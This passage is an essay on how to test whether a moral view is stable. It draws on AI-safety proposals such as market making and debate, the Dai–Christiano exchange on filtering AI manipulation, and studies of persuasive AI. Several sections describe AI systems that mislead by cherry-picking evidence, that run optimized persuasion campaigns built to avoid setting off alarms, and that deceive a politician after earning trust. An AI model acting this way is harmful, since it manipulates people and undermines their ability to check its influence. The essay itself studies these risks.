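A searcher with Hubinger's incentives looks for whatever moves the hearer, and Shah objects that this isn't the same as looking for what is relevant. In his example, the searcher wants to mislead someone about the sum of a hundred numbers. It says that it picked two at random and got 20 and 30, so the total should be about 2,500. It actually picked two of the largest, and the total is about 1,000. The searcher could mislead Ana in the same way by describing the worst shed in the country and calling it typical.

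Hubinger answers that another text can expose the trick, and a good predictor will allow for that. He also suggests storing a copy of the searcher with each text, so that a later version can question it, inspect its workings, and show the hearer that it lied. Shah replies that exposure works only if the exchange is long enough for all the necessary texts. He imagines a hearer who can inspect a row of coins one at a time. She counts every unseen coin as half a head, so each coin the searcher reveals changes her estimate by half a head. With a thousand coins and room for a hundred texts, 900 coins remain unseen. If Ana's view rests on many small considerations, a short exchange could produce the same kind of error. The exchange could also stop too early, since no single text moves her much.

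Hubinger concedes that some bad arguments might convince people more than any good one does, even after they have heard every possible counterargument. Perhaps a story about a clever hen would sway Ana more than everything she could learn about hens in general. The method would then correctly identify the view she would end up with, but that view would still be wrong.

### Adding a thousand numbers

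Hubinger built his proposal on an earlier one, AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems defend different answers and a human judges which argued better. He thinks market making is at least as good at finding a person's considered view, because a debate includes only the best arguments for the two most convincing positions. If one debater says eating chicken is fine and the other says it's wrong, Ana may never hear the case for eating only chickens that have lived well.

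Shah thinks debate can handle harder questions, and he explains why with two classes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. NP contains the yes-or-no problems where a yes can be proved with something short and quick to check. Whether a huge sudoku has a solution is one example, since a completed grid is easy to check. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical one is whether the first player can force a win in a complicated board game. One winning line of play doesn't prove this, because the first player needs an answer to every reply. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

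Shah compares market making to NP, because the searcher has to give the hearer everything she needs to reach the right conclusion herself. Debate corresponds to PSPACE, because the hearer only has to say which of two arguments is better.

His example is adding a long list of numbers when each argument may mention only two numbers and their sum. In a debate about a list of 1,024 numbers, one system says that the total is 5,000, made up of 2,400 from the first half and 2,600 from the second. Its opponent disputes the figure for one half, and they split that half again. After ten splits, they are arguing about a single number, which Ana can look up. With market making, Ana has no reason to believe a claim about half the list, so the searcher must take her through 1,023 additions.

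Hubinger's answer is to let the searcher quote the predictor. The searcher can say that the predictor gives 2,400 for the first half and 2,600 for the second, and Ana only needs to check that these add up to 5,000. If the predictor is right about every shorter list, one text is enough to expose a wrong total. The predictor will be right about lists of one number, because Ana can check those, so it must also be right about lists of two, then four, and so on up to the full list.

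Shah doubts training would get that far. Ana would have to trust the predictor on sums she can't check while it is still making mistakes, and her feedback would then reinforce those mistakes. Two mistakes could also support each other. The searcher could justify "8 − 5 = 2" by quoting the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and justify that answer by quoting the subtraction. Addition avoids such circles because every long list breaks down into shorter ones, but Shah says it won't be clear for most questions which cases are simpler.

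Hubinger's answer seems poorly suited to ethics. In reflective equilibrium, judgments and principles support each other, so there may be no simplest moral question for the predictor to build up from.

Hubinger later proved what market making could do in theory in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, assuming perfectly trained models and a human who can solve any problem whose difficulty grows only moderately with its size. His updated list in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* puts debate at PSPACE and market making at EXP, a class that contains all of PSPACE. Debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP, which contains all of EXP, so Shah's ranking doesn't hold for every version of the two methods. But commenters object that no physical machine could reach the perfect play the proofs assume, and that real people can't multiply a trillion numbers, which counts as an easy problem in the theory.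 The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, in *Computational Complexity Theory*, still includes the questions of when such methods have good equilibria and how large their errors can be.

### What researchers have built since

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) showed that existing language models can play both roles in the proposal. Holmes left out the training and didn't evaluate whether the proposal works.

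Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a simplified version on sixteen models from three families, also without training. One copy of a model gave a verdict and rated its confidence from 0 to 1. A second copy of the same model then wrote one sentence meant to move that rating as far as possible without making anything up, and the first copy answered again. The exchange ended after ten verdicts, or earlier if the last three ratings were within 0.2 of each other. Three of the five question sets were moral. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from each model's first answer to its last.

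| Questions | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| General knowledge | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Everyday moral dilemmas | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| Basic right and wrong | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| Justice | −0.3 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

(For the GPT models on justice, the paper prints an average of −1.0, but its five individual results average −0.3.)

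Individual models varied much more. One mid-sized Qwen model gained 20 points on justice, while the larger of OpenAI's two open models lost 3 points on everyday dilemmas. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8 percent higher than with debate, but give far less detail about that comparison.

This study used moral questions, but it scored the answers against a key and didn't measure stability. The gains are net figures, so they don't show how many answers changed. There was no separate hearer, and the "prediction" was just the model's own current opinion. The searcher had one sentence to change that opinion, so an opinion may have held firm only because the searcher was weak. The stopping rule is also loose, since a model that went from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.7 would count as settled despite dropping by 0.1 every round.

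*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends market making from yes-or-no forecasts to any decision and changes what earns a reward. Copies of an AI system supply information one after another, until one of them expects to gain nothing by adding more. The hearer records what she would decide after each piece. At the end, using everything she has heard, she estimates how much each piece improved her decision and rewards it accordingly. If a text led Ana to a worse decision, the copy that wrote it would lose reward, however much the text changed her mind.

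They have the hearer pay only at the end because immediate payment rewards half-truths. In one example, a claim raises the probability of an event from 10 to 40 percent, and further context lowers it to 20. A seller paid immediately earns more by leaving out that context.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that in equilibrium the first copy offers something that no later copy can profitably add to, and the rest stay silent. As with Hubinger's settled price, the silence doesn't guarantee that the hearer has the right answer. Suppose a sound argument against eating chicken has a mistaken rebuttal that is easy to make, and answering that rebuttal would take an expensive study. The rebuttal would win, so nobody would offer the sound argument. A tester would see the searcher stay silent, even though it knew an argument that would have reversed Ana's view if someone had paid for the study. Pallavi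 Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove a limit on how bad such outcomes can get, but haven't yet. They built a working server for these markets but ran no tests on moral questions.

### When the whole set is written down

Abstract argumentation, an area of computer science, represents a dispute as a set of arguments and records which ones attack which others. *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (Mailly and Rossit, 2020) starts from a finite list of every argument that could come up and every attack between them, so the reference set is complete by definition. People have already raised some of these arguments and may raise any of the others later. An argument is stable if its status, accepted or not accepted, is the same in every possible future. Researchers know how hard it is to check whether an argument is stable in this sense.

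A small example is the set of reasons Ana gained and lost while reading about lame chickens. The claim is that eating chicken is permissible because chickens suffer very little. The painkiller study attacks this claim, and the second laboratory's failed replication attacks the study. The fact that the second laboratory's birds were hardly lame attacks the replication.

If people have raised only the claim so far, each of the other three arguments may or may not come up, which gives eight possible futures. One standard rule accepts an argument if nothing attacks it, or if arguments already accepted defeat all its attackers. Under this rule, the claim survives in five futures and falls in three, so it isn't stable. It falls if the study comes up alone, with only the flaw, or with both other arguments.

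A fifth argument might be that the journal has withdrawn the study as fraudulent. If someone has already raised it and nothing on the list attacks it, the study fails in all eight futures, so the claim is stable even before the other three arguments come up.

The number of futures doubles with each argument that people haven't raised yet. Nineteen such arguments give 524,288 futures, and three hundred give more than 10⁹⁰. One future in which a claim's status changes is enough to prove the claim unstable, and under this rule a computer can check such a future quickly. Proving that a claim is stable can require ruling out a change in every future. Mailly and Rossit describe the problem as intractable in theory, though existing software often solves it efficiently.

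They also describe a shortcut that other researchers developed for a simpler, related problem, with internet trade fraud in mind. It runs fast even on large cases and is always right when it reports that a conclusion is stable, but it misses some stable conclusions. By contrast, when a searcher like Hubinger's fails, an unstable view can look stable.

These methods test whether an argument is well defended, not whether Ana will be persuaded. Someone also has to draw the arrows, and people who disagree about meat will often disagree about whether one argument defeats another. *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* partly allows for this by letting attacks as well as arguments be uncertain, which increases the number of futures. A tester could do this for the twenty arguments in Ana's course reader. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of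 a Set of Arguments* (2025) addresses which uncertainties to settle first to reach stability. In the chicken example, before anyone learned of the fraud, the tester would have started with the study, because ruling it out would have made the claim stable whatever happened to the other two arguments.

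## Testing against arguments from a trusted source

A test that includes every possible text includes lies and threats, and a program searching for texts that sway Ana will probably find some of them. A tester could avoid most of these by letting Ana hear about chicken only from a trusted generator, a source that isn't trying to move her to a chosen conclusion. The reference distribution is then whatever that source tends to produce, so if it never invents studies, Ana's view doesn't have to survive invented studies.

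People already take advice more seriously when they trust its source. Ana would probably give more weight to an argument against eating chicken if it came from her doctor than if it came from a man selling tofu. But she might trust the doctor for several reasons, and those reasons don't always occur together.

### What "non-adversarial" can mean

A source might count as non-adversarial because it isn't trying to persuade the listener, because nobody chose its arguments for their effect, or because it has usually been right.

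Priya writes a food newsletter and wants her readers to keep opening it. Each week she tests ten arguments on a small group of readers and sends everyone the one that changed the most minds, in whichever direction. She never checks facts, and many of her items turn out to be false. She isn't trying to lead Ana to any particular conclusion about chicken, but she chooses arguments for their effect and has a poor record of accuracy.

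Owen chairs a public meeting about new broiler sheds, and he has a stake in the outcome because he would love Ana to give up chicken. The rules require him to read out residents' letters in the order they arrived, and he does, so the letters are unselected and his wishes don't affect what she hears. But the letters are an unreliable source, because most of the residents know little about farming and their letters at past meetings were full of mistakes.

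Marta, as before, wants Ana to stop eating chicken and gives her only the argument most likely to persuade her. Suppose Marta is also a vet, and nobody has ever caught her in a mistake about chickens. She has an excellent record but fails on both other counts. Even if everything she tells Ana is true, it can still mislead Ana, because Marta leaves out whatever counts against her conclusion.

A good track record can even make deception easier. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical AI system that wants to convince a busy politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The system has already given the politician a lot of surprisingly correct advice, and it tells the lie in the same helpful tone.

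How a source chooses its arguments matters most for estimating a reversal rate. Owen's hopes and Priya's indifference don't themselves change the rate. But a tester can rarely watch someone choose arguments, so a source's motives are useful indirect evidence of how it chose them. The record also matters because it helps Ana judge, after she has changed her mind, whether she was right to.

A source can also be too careful. Suppose Ana's doctor is so anxious not to influence her that he leaves out anything upsetting, including how chickens die. Her view will survive everything he says, but he will have left out the arguments that might have changed it, so the test will make her view look more stable than it is.

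### A filter for manipulated messages

Wei Dai and Paul Christiano argued about whether software could keep manipulative arguments away from people. They were discussing Christiano's story about AI systems slipping out of human control. Dai asked what stopped the people in the story from going collectively insane as nations and political factions aimed AI-written propaganda at each other. Christiano replied that the AI systems in the story could still defend people against this, so most people would never encounter the propaganda. He pictured automated systems reading most of his messages first and telling him what effect each was meant to have. He thought filtering would make up less than half of the defense, which would also include things like legal liability and keeping track of who is good to talk to.

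Dai then described an attack. He would tell his own AI assistant to talk to Christiano in Dai's name, for a very long time if necessary, until Christiano believed some moral theory and began spreading it to his friends. The assistant would also try not to set off any alarms. Dai couldn't see how Christiano's software would distinguish the attack from an ordinary conversation about what is right.

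The best solution Dai could think of was a filter that models what an uncompromised Dai would say. It would treat anything outside or at the edges of that range as possible evidence that an AI system had manipulated him and was now using him to reach Christiano. Since people change their minds, the filter would also have to predict how an uncompromised Dai would change his.

He saw a serious problem with this. Suppose he changed his mind for good reasons, in a direction the model hadn't predicted. His own assistant might warn him that telling Christiano would make Christiano's AI more suspicious of him and more likely to block him, so he might say nothing. Humanity's moral progress would then depend more on what the filters predict and let through than on what people think.

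A filter like this would also distort a test of Ana's view. Suppose one argument in a thousand would reverse her view, and the filter blocks the most unusual 1 percent of messages. Arguments that change people's minds are often unusual, so suppose the filter blocks 90 percent of the ones that would reverse her view. Her reversal rate would drop from 0.1 percent to about 0.01 percent. Her view would look ten times as stable only because the filter hid most of the arguments that would reverse it. In Aristotle's Greece, a filter trained on what slaveholders normally said would have flagged any slaveholder who had come to think slavery was wrong.

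Dai's larger worry was that such a mistake could become permanent. If the first filters are bad, people need to work together to improve them, but they can't tell whether someone proposing a change is trying to sabotage the filter. He also worried that people might ask AI systems to protect their present values from drifting when nobody can reliably distinguish drift from progress. Christiano agreed that even a protected civilization might need to decide which of its own changes were undesirable, but he thought people could treat this separately from the problem of building AI systems that do what they want.

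### Whether a defender can match an attacker

Christiano said he had meant something different from Dai's filter. He would look at a message's likely effects instead of trying to work out whether someone had compromised the sender. In his view, recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. This is clearest when an attacker generates many messages and sends the one that seems most likely to manipulate the target, because an equally skilled defender can read that message and make the same prediction. If a message would lead Christiano to a false belief, his assistant can explain the error, and if it contains a threat, the assistant can help him stick to his policy on threats.

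He also gave a short argument that a well-informed assistant can't be led in a direction the attacker can predict. In an example with invented numbers, Ana's assistant wants to know what she would think of eating chicken after ideal deliberation. It considers "permissible" and "wrong" equally likely, and it can observe only what the real Ana says.

| | Without Marta's message | With Marta's message |
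|---|---|---|
| Ana says "wrong" if ideal deliberation would lead her to "wrong" | 70% | 90% |
| Ana says "wrong" if it would lead her to "permissible" | 10% | 70% |
| Assistant's estimate for "wrong" after Ana says "wrong" | 87.5% | 56% |
| Assistant's estimate for "wrong" after Ana says "permissible" | 25% | 25% |

Marta's message doubles the chance that Ana says "wrong", from 40 to 80 percent. But the assistant knows about the message, so it gives Ana's "wrong" less weight. Averaged over Ana's two possible answers, its estimate is 50 percent with or without the message, so Marta can't expect to change the estimate by sending it. The drawback is that Ana's opinion now tells the assistant less about what she would think on reflection.

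But the assistant needs the numbers in the first two rows, which depend on what ideal deliberation would conclude. Christiano acknowledged that nobody has a definition of the ideal process. He also said that the comparison between attacker and defender becomes less clear if one can't tell deliberation from manipulation.

Dai answered that the attack he had in mind looks like a normal conversation about philosophy, except that an AI system has optimized it to reach a particular conclusion. It may include a false philosophical claim that neither Christiano nor his assistant can recognize as false. To be sure of catching it, they would first need to solve metaphilosophy, the problem of which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions in philosophy.

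Dai seems to be right about this. The equal skill that Christiano describes is skill at predicting what a message will do. Good arguments change people's minds too, so predicting that a message will change someone's mind doesn't show whether its argument is good. Marta only has to predict that an argument will make Ana give up chicken. Ana's assistant can predict this too, but it also has to work out whether giving up chicken would be a mistake.

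Christiano replied that he had been thinking of people under attack while they went about their ordinary business, not while they tried to answer hard moral questions together. He would postpone those questions until the danger had passed. People could tell their AI systems not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good, and to rely on carefully chosen material for any new moral progress. He was more concerned about whether people would postpone these questions or keep arguing on the internet without protection. His advice leaves a tester with the original problem, because somebody still has to choose the material.

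### Ten arguments in a row

Christiano then considered a subtler attack, in which the attacker thinks of a few things a person might plausibly say and sends the one that most favors the attacker's conclusion. Each message looks natural, but the errors add up. Christiano thought a defender would notice after a few messages that the errors kept pushing in the same direction.

Christiano conceded that this defense has a gap. A defender can tell which of two messages favors a conclusion more, but sees only the message that was sent, not the natural alternatives the attacker rejected. So the defender can't tell whether the messages favor the conclusion surprisingly often or whether honest deliberation leads there. Christiano thought this problem could arise only when the right answer depends on things that other people know and the defender doesn't, or when the defender has reasons to defer to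 a process that includes other people. These conditions may cover much of ethics, since few people work out their moral views alone.

Suppose a new acquaintance gives Ana ten arguments about eating chicken, and all ten are against it. This would be suspicious if an honest person's arguments were equally likely to be for or against, because the chance of ten in a row against would be one half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. But if eating chicken is wrong, most of an honest person's arguments would probably be against it. If 90 percent are, the chance of ten in a row is about 35 percent.

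Suppose Ana thinks there is a 1 percent chance that her acquaintance brings only arguments against eating chicken. After she hears ten such arguments in a row, that chance should rise to 91 percent if she thinks an honest source's arguments would be evenly split, but only to about 3 percent if she thinks 90 percent of them would oppose eating chicken. Her judgment of the acquaintance therefore depends heavily on what she already believes about the arguments.

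Hearing more arguments from the acquaintance won't necessarily help Ana. Suppose honest arguments are evenly split for and against eating chicken, but the acquaintance thinks of two each time and, if either is against it, uses that one. Three quarters of the arguments Ana hears will then be against eating chicken. An honest person would give her the same mixture if three quarters of all arguments were against it. Ana can't tell these cases apart by counting her acquaintance's arguments, however many she hears. She would have to see the arguments the acquaintance rejected, or find out from other people what share of arguments are against eating chicken.

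An assistant that can't tell them apart might warn Ana that a letter is one-sided and offer her the best replies. But people fall for bad counterarguments as well as bad arguments, so almost any letter would have persuasive replies, and she would learn little from the warning. Reading the replies would also expose her to a second persuader. Tom might stop sending her arguments if he expected her assistant to talk her into the opposite view every time.

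### AI systems as trusted generators

An AI system has some advantages as a source. It has no income that depends on the conclusion and no personal desire to win the argument. A tester can ask it for a thousand arguments, record every draft, and start again with a fresh copy. These advantages mostly concern its motives and how it chooses among drafts, but its developers shaped its arguments before the tester asked for any.

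Suppose a developer wants to make a system better at moral philosophy. An obvious method is to have it write arguments, ask professional philosophers to grade them, and train it to write more like the highly graded ones. This rewards arguments that philosophers find persuasive, whether or not they are correct. Even a friendly system that isn't trying to lead Ana to any conclusion could learn to give her extremely persuasive bad advice. Because the selection took place during training, the tester might see the system write a single draft and wrongly conclude that there was no selection.

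The developer could try to correct this by penalizing arguments that win approval and later prove to be wrong, but that works only where someone can prove them wrong. The system might learn to avoid persuasive errors about mathematics while still making them about chickens, especially if some kinds of mistake occur only in philosophy. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, suggests in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that ethics may be especially hard to evaluate, even compared with other conceptual research.

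If a source becomes persuasive enough, being persuaded by it stops being informative. Suppose Ana starts at 50 percent on some claim, and her source can convince her of 90 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. When it convinces her, she should be 75 percent confident. If it could instead convince her of 99 percent of true claims and 97 percent of false ones, she should be only about 50.5 percent confident. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that this problem could affect beliefs formed through argument in general when highly persuasive AI-written arguments are common and AI systems aren't reliably truthful. It calls this undercutting defeat, meaning that people lose their reason for a belief without getting evidence that the belief is false.

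In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic and puts the odds at about 60 percent that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One proposal is for human philosophers to grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether they reach conclusions the philosophers like. The best systems then grade the next generation, and so on. This could work if recognizing good philosophy is easier than producing it, as it seems to be for people who can admire a great philosopher but can't write like one.

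Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ladder may lead to different moral views, because an ideal follower of Kant might reason as well as an ideal utilitarian. The proposed safeguard, training several systems separately and trusting them where they agree, is reasonable, but systems that learned from the same books and the same graders may also share mistakes. Graders will also find it hard to judge reasoning without being influenced by its conclusions. A Forethought podcast discusses how selecting against moral conclusions that humans find weird could lock in something mediocre. A grader in ancient Athens might have given low marks to a system that said slavery was wrong, and sincerely believed the marks were for poor reasoning.

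The researcher Carl Shulman proposes a different plan. Developers would build several very capable systems that reason in different ways, for instance by giving different weight to intuitions or simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then trust the best performer on questions that nobody can check. That system would have a track record, but not in ethics. Two systems could make identical forecasts about egg prices and still disagree about whether a hen's pain matters as much as a person's. Bentham's Bulldog grants that moral knowledge may require the right starting intuitions, in which case success in other fields wouldn't guarantee moral knowledge.

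Even a system that reasoned very well would belong to somebody. The main concern in *Sophistry on steroids?* is that a small number of powerful actors could come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments". If most testers used one company's model, a change to its training could alter the results for Ana and all her neighbors at once. Their agreement could then be mistaken for independent evidence.

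### A model that graded its own arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind paper, tested whether a model that learned to argue well would also judge better. Training roughly halved how often the model's verdicts flipped with the order of the options, but barely changed how often it sided with whoever was telling the story. The researchers drew the dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*. A logic program checked that either of the two duties in each dilemma could be fulfilled, but not both, and 156 of 185 candidates passed.

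The model then wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from each of five ethical positions, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. It compared every pair in both orders, and if its preference changed with the order, the researchers counted a tie. They then trained the model to write more arguments like the ones it preferred.

Before training, the model was a fairly good judge of arguments written by people. When it chose the same argument regardless of the order in which the pair was presented, its choice matched human ratings 78.5 percent of the time, rising to 93.3 percent where the ratings differed most. The researchers therefore had some reason to think its grades measured argument quality.

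| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to personal dilemmas that are indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Replies that accept the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Fables where it picks the right moral from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive, but its moral judgment didn't improve on any of the measures meant to test it. It used "must" and "should" more often in its arguments and "because" less often. If Ana took firmness as a sign of good judgment, she would trust the trained model more, even though it was slightly worse at the fables and more willing to accept whatever framing she gave it.

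The researchers tested one small model and trained each version only once. No human graded the arguments it wrote. The framing figures come from the model's own scoring, which classified 5.2 percent of the original replies as accepting the user's framing. A larger model classified 54.3 percent of them that way, though its scoring also showed an increase. A fable's official moral is also not a moral truth. Still, the study gives a case in which a model learned to produce arguments it rated highly without becoming a better moral judge.

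### Who vouches for the source?

To rely on a source's record in ethics, a tester needs to know how often it has been right. Anyone can check a weather forecast by waiting to see whether it rains, but to check a source's answer to Ana's question, someone would already have to know whether eating chicken is permissible. If they knew that, there would be little need to ask whether her view is stable.

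In a 2026 interview, Forethought and Dai discussed whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI systems to answer crucial questions about the long-run future. Ana faces the same question on a smaller scale. Without an account of what good moral reasoning is, she may trust whichever sources agree with her.

Suppose she has ten possible sources. Six of them think eating chicken is fine, and 1 percent of their arguments would reverse her view. The other four think it's wrong, and 6 percent of theirs would. If she draws equally from all ten, her reversal rate is 3 percent. But she considers the four misguided on this subject and drops them, which reduces the rate to 1 percent. She may be right about them, but then she knew something about the ethics of eating chicken before the test began, and the test can't have justified that knowledge.

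Many people would also judge a method of moral reasoning by whether it contradicts something they already believe. Luis, for example, would trust only a source that says eating meat is fine, so he would take any argument that might change his mind as proof that its source was unreliable.

The test isn't completely circular, though. A tester doesn't need a position on chickens to reject a source that invents studies or contradicts itself. The tester can also reject one that condones torturing people for fun, since almost everybody agrees that's wrong. But many sources that pass these checks will still disagree about chickens.

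### Trusting the procedure

One reply is that Ana needs only a fair procedure, not a source that knows the moral truth. A source could argue both sides equally well, publish the rule by which it picked its arguments, and keep its rejected drafts. The drafts would be especially useful because Christiano's defender couldn't see such drafts. A tester who doesn't know which side is right could still ask committed vegetarians whether they would sign the brief against eating chicken, and ask poultry farmers the same about the brief for it.

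This is a good reply, and it makes some version of the standard usable today. But "equally well" could mean equal effort or equal effect. Suppose the best honest case against eating chicken would convince 60 percent of undecided readers, and the best honest case for it 20 percent. A source that aimed for equal effect would have to weaken one case or pad the other until they matched, which would conceal that one was stronger. A source that aimed for equal effort would avoid this problem by spending the same time and number of drafts on each side.

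A source that searches equally hard for arguments on both sides can still favor one side by accident. Suppose arguments against eating chicken average 6 out of 10 for persuasiveness, with a standard deviation of 1, and arguments for eating it average 4, with a standard deviation of 2. The best of a hundred draws from a bell curve is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the best argument against eating chicken will score about 8.5 and the best argument for it about 9. The side with weaker arguments on average wins because its arguments vary more. A source that drew one argument at random for each side would avoid this, though Ana would then hear more mediocre arguments.

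A source can also argue both sides well and still have poor judgment. The DeepMind model learned to defend all five ethical positions in the same confident style, and the researchers warn that their method could produce persuasive rationalizations for a verdict chosen beforehand.

Someone also has to decide which positions get a brief. A tester who puts equal effort into the cases for "eating chicken is permissible" and "eating chicken is wrong" treats both as worth hearing. Few testers would do the same for "slavery is permissible", and they would be right not to, but the rule of equal effort doesn't explain why. An ancient Athenian tester following the same rule might have left out the case against slavery because it seemed too strange to consider.

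## Testing against arguments an idealized self would accept

Whoever tests a moral view has to decide which sources and positions deserve consideration, and a tester in ancient Athens might have decided badly. An idealized version of the person who holds the view, better informed and less prone to mistakes, could decide instead. Ana's idealized self knows the facts about chickens, has plenty of time and reasons well. Ana's actual view counts as stable if it survives the arguments that her idealized self would accept.

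### A screener or a judge

Idealized Ana could serve as a screener or a judge. As a screener, she throws out the bad arguments, and the real Ana hears the rest and makes up her own mind. As a judge, she hears the arguments herself, and the real Ana's view passes if it matches idealized Ana's conclusion.

A person's view can survive the arguments her idealized self accepts and still differ from her idealized self's view. Suppose the best argument against eating chicken is a forty-page analysis of brain recordings. Idealized Ana follows it, finds it sound and stops believing that eating chicken is permissible. The real Ana reads the same analysis, can't follow it and keeps that belief.

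A view can also fail against the screened arguments even though the idealized self agrees with it. Suppose idealized Ana approves ten arguments about eating chicken, four against and six for, and after weighing them all she still finds it permissible. The real Ana reads the same ten in a week, can't stop thinking about the one that describes a broiler shed, and gives up her view that eating chicken is permissible.

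A screener supplies a reference set of arguments, so Ana has a reversal rate as before once the tester assigns probabilities to them. A judge supplies only an opinion to compare with Ana's. This comparison can expose a problem that screening misses. Ana's brother Luis keeps his view through every screened argument because he ignores them all, but a Luis who listened might disagree with him. However, a judge also passes people who agree with it by luck. If Ana had chosen her view by tossing a coin, she would have an even chance of passing, though she might drop the view at the first objection.

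Peter Railton connects the two selves more closely in his account of well-being. He holds that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the information this better self could reliably convey to the person limits what it could reasonably want him to want. Under a similar rule for moral views, the judge could not hold the forty pages against the real Ana unless someone could get their point across to her.

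### Arguments that "merely change our minds"

Yudkowsky gives idealized selves a larger role by using them to explain what people mean by "right", as described on the online forum LessWrong's page about extrapolated volition. On this theory, when Ana asks whether eating chicken is right, she is asking what her present way of making decisions would lead to if she knew more, had time to consider more arguments, and understood and controlled herself better.

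People do a simple version of this test every day. A friend asks for orange juice, you find only lemonade, and you bring it because you think your friend would want it, knowing there is no orange juice. A harder case is someone who wants revenge on a family but would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Another person campaigns to outlaw green shoes and sincerely believes the motive is kindness, but would stop after seeing a printout of their emotions that showed a good deal of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes.

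The extrapolation starts from what a person values now and includes the arguments that might change her mind about it. It also includes conditions she would endorse for telling "valid arguments" from "arguments that merely change our minds". Without those conditions, anything that changes her mind would count, which, according to LessWrong's page, might include a pattern of rotating spirals that hacks her brain.

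This largely repairs the test against all texts up to some length. Ana might give up her view after a threat, a flashing pattern or an invented report about pain in chickens, but she wouldn't endorse changing her mind for any of those reasons, and idealized Ana would know that the report was false. These texts drop out of the reference set because Ana herself would reject them, and nobody else has to vouch for a source. The set can also include good arguments that no one has made yet. A slaveholder in Aristotle's Greece would have to answer objections that his contemporaries never wrote down, if an idealized version of him would have accepted them.

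The theory also keeps the standard fixed when someone tampers with Ana's mind. A pill that made her want to kill people wouldn't make killing right, because what she means by "right" depends on extrapolating her mind as it was before she took it. A tester can adopt this rule without accepting the theory, by basing idealized Ana on the real Ana as she was before the test. The text being tested then can't change the standard used to judge it, even if it changes Ana.

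### A novel that turns readers into egoists

This test depends on what separates valid arguments from the rest, which is hard to state. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* discusses Carl Shulman's suggestion to distrust persuasion that would have worked whatever its content. If a speech talked Ana out of eating chicken, a tester could keep the music, the flattery and the confident voice but use them to promote the opposite conclusion. If the new speech works equally well, the reasons in the first one probably didn't persuade her.

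Carlsmith sees two difficulties. First, people become attached to whatever town and family they grow up with, and few would call that brainwashing. Second, some texts might hijack a mind only because of their particular content. His example is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too thinks of it as brainwashing, but after reading it she would say that it had shown her a more compelling way to live. Being able to predict this change doesn't tell her which opinion of the book is right.

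Slaughterhouse footage may play the same role for Ana as the novel. The footage is accurate, and she expects it to turn her against meat. She could see it as a fact she has been avoiding, or as a shock that would cloud her judgment for months. Idealized Ana watches the footage if the tester takes the first view and skips it if the tester takes the second, but the tester can't tell from the footage which view is correct.

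### Going in circles

Suppose the tester defines valid arguments as the ones idealized Ana would accept, and defines idealized Ana as someone who has heard the valid arguments. These definitions are circular. To find out whether the argument from marginal cases is valid, the tester has to determine whether idealized Ana would accept it. But to specify which arguments she has heard, the tester must already know whether that one is valid.

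Carlsmith objects that a test is too easy to satisfy if it requires only that an idealized self endorse the process that produced her. Someone who brainwashed him into caring only about paperclips could also make him regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. Similarly, if one copy of Ana spent a year living with a poultry farmer, another at an animal sanctuary and a third in a library, each might come back sure that hers was the experience that shows people the truth.

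The tester could avoid this circularity by using Ana's present opinion of what makes an argument good, but Carlsmith points out that this treats her opinion about methods as infallible while leaving everything else open to correction. If Ana now believes that anything that makes her cry is manipulative, idealized Ana will never hear a truth that would make her cry. It's also unclear why Ana's opinion about methods should outrank her opinion about chicken. If a method implied that she should give up something she cared about deeply, she might reasonably start to doubt the method.

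A third option is to leave out her attitudes and give idealized Ana all the facts. A list of facts isn't a list of good arguments, so this doesn't immediately bring back the circularity. It also has some appeal, since someone who knew every fact couldn't worry that she had missed one. But Ana could know exactly how a hen feels and how much a family enjoys its Sunday roast, and still not know how to weigh one against the other. Carlsmith thinks that if she can't work out what to want for its own sake from her present knowledge, she won't be able to with perfect knowledge either.

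So the tester has to specify how idealized Ana decides, as well as what she knows. She could give more weight to simple principles or to strong intuitions. She could decide while calm or while passionate, alone or by a vote among copies of herself. Nick Beckstead suggested to Carlsmith that she should reason in whatever way works in subjects with right answers, such as physics. Carlsmith asks why the methods that work in physics should govern a subject that, on the theory he is examining, has no independent truth to get right.

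How much the idealized self reflects is also a choice. Carlsmith imagines defining value as whatever ten copies of him would want after reflecting for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step for a thousand years each. He sees no reason to choose those numbers over a hundred copies or a billion years, or not to add another layer of checkers. Gaus avoids this problem by requiring only a respectable amount of reasoning, but then idealized Ana could still make mistakes that more reasoning would correct, and she was supposed to be free of those.

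### The same two arguments in two orders

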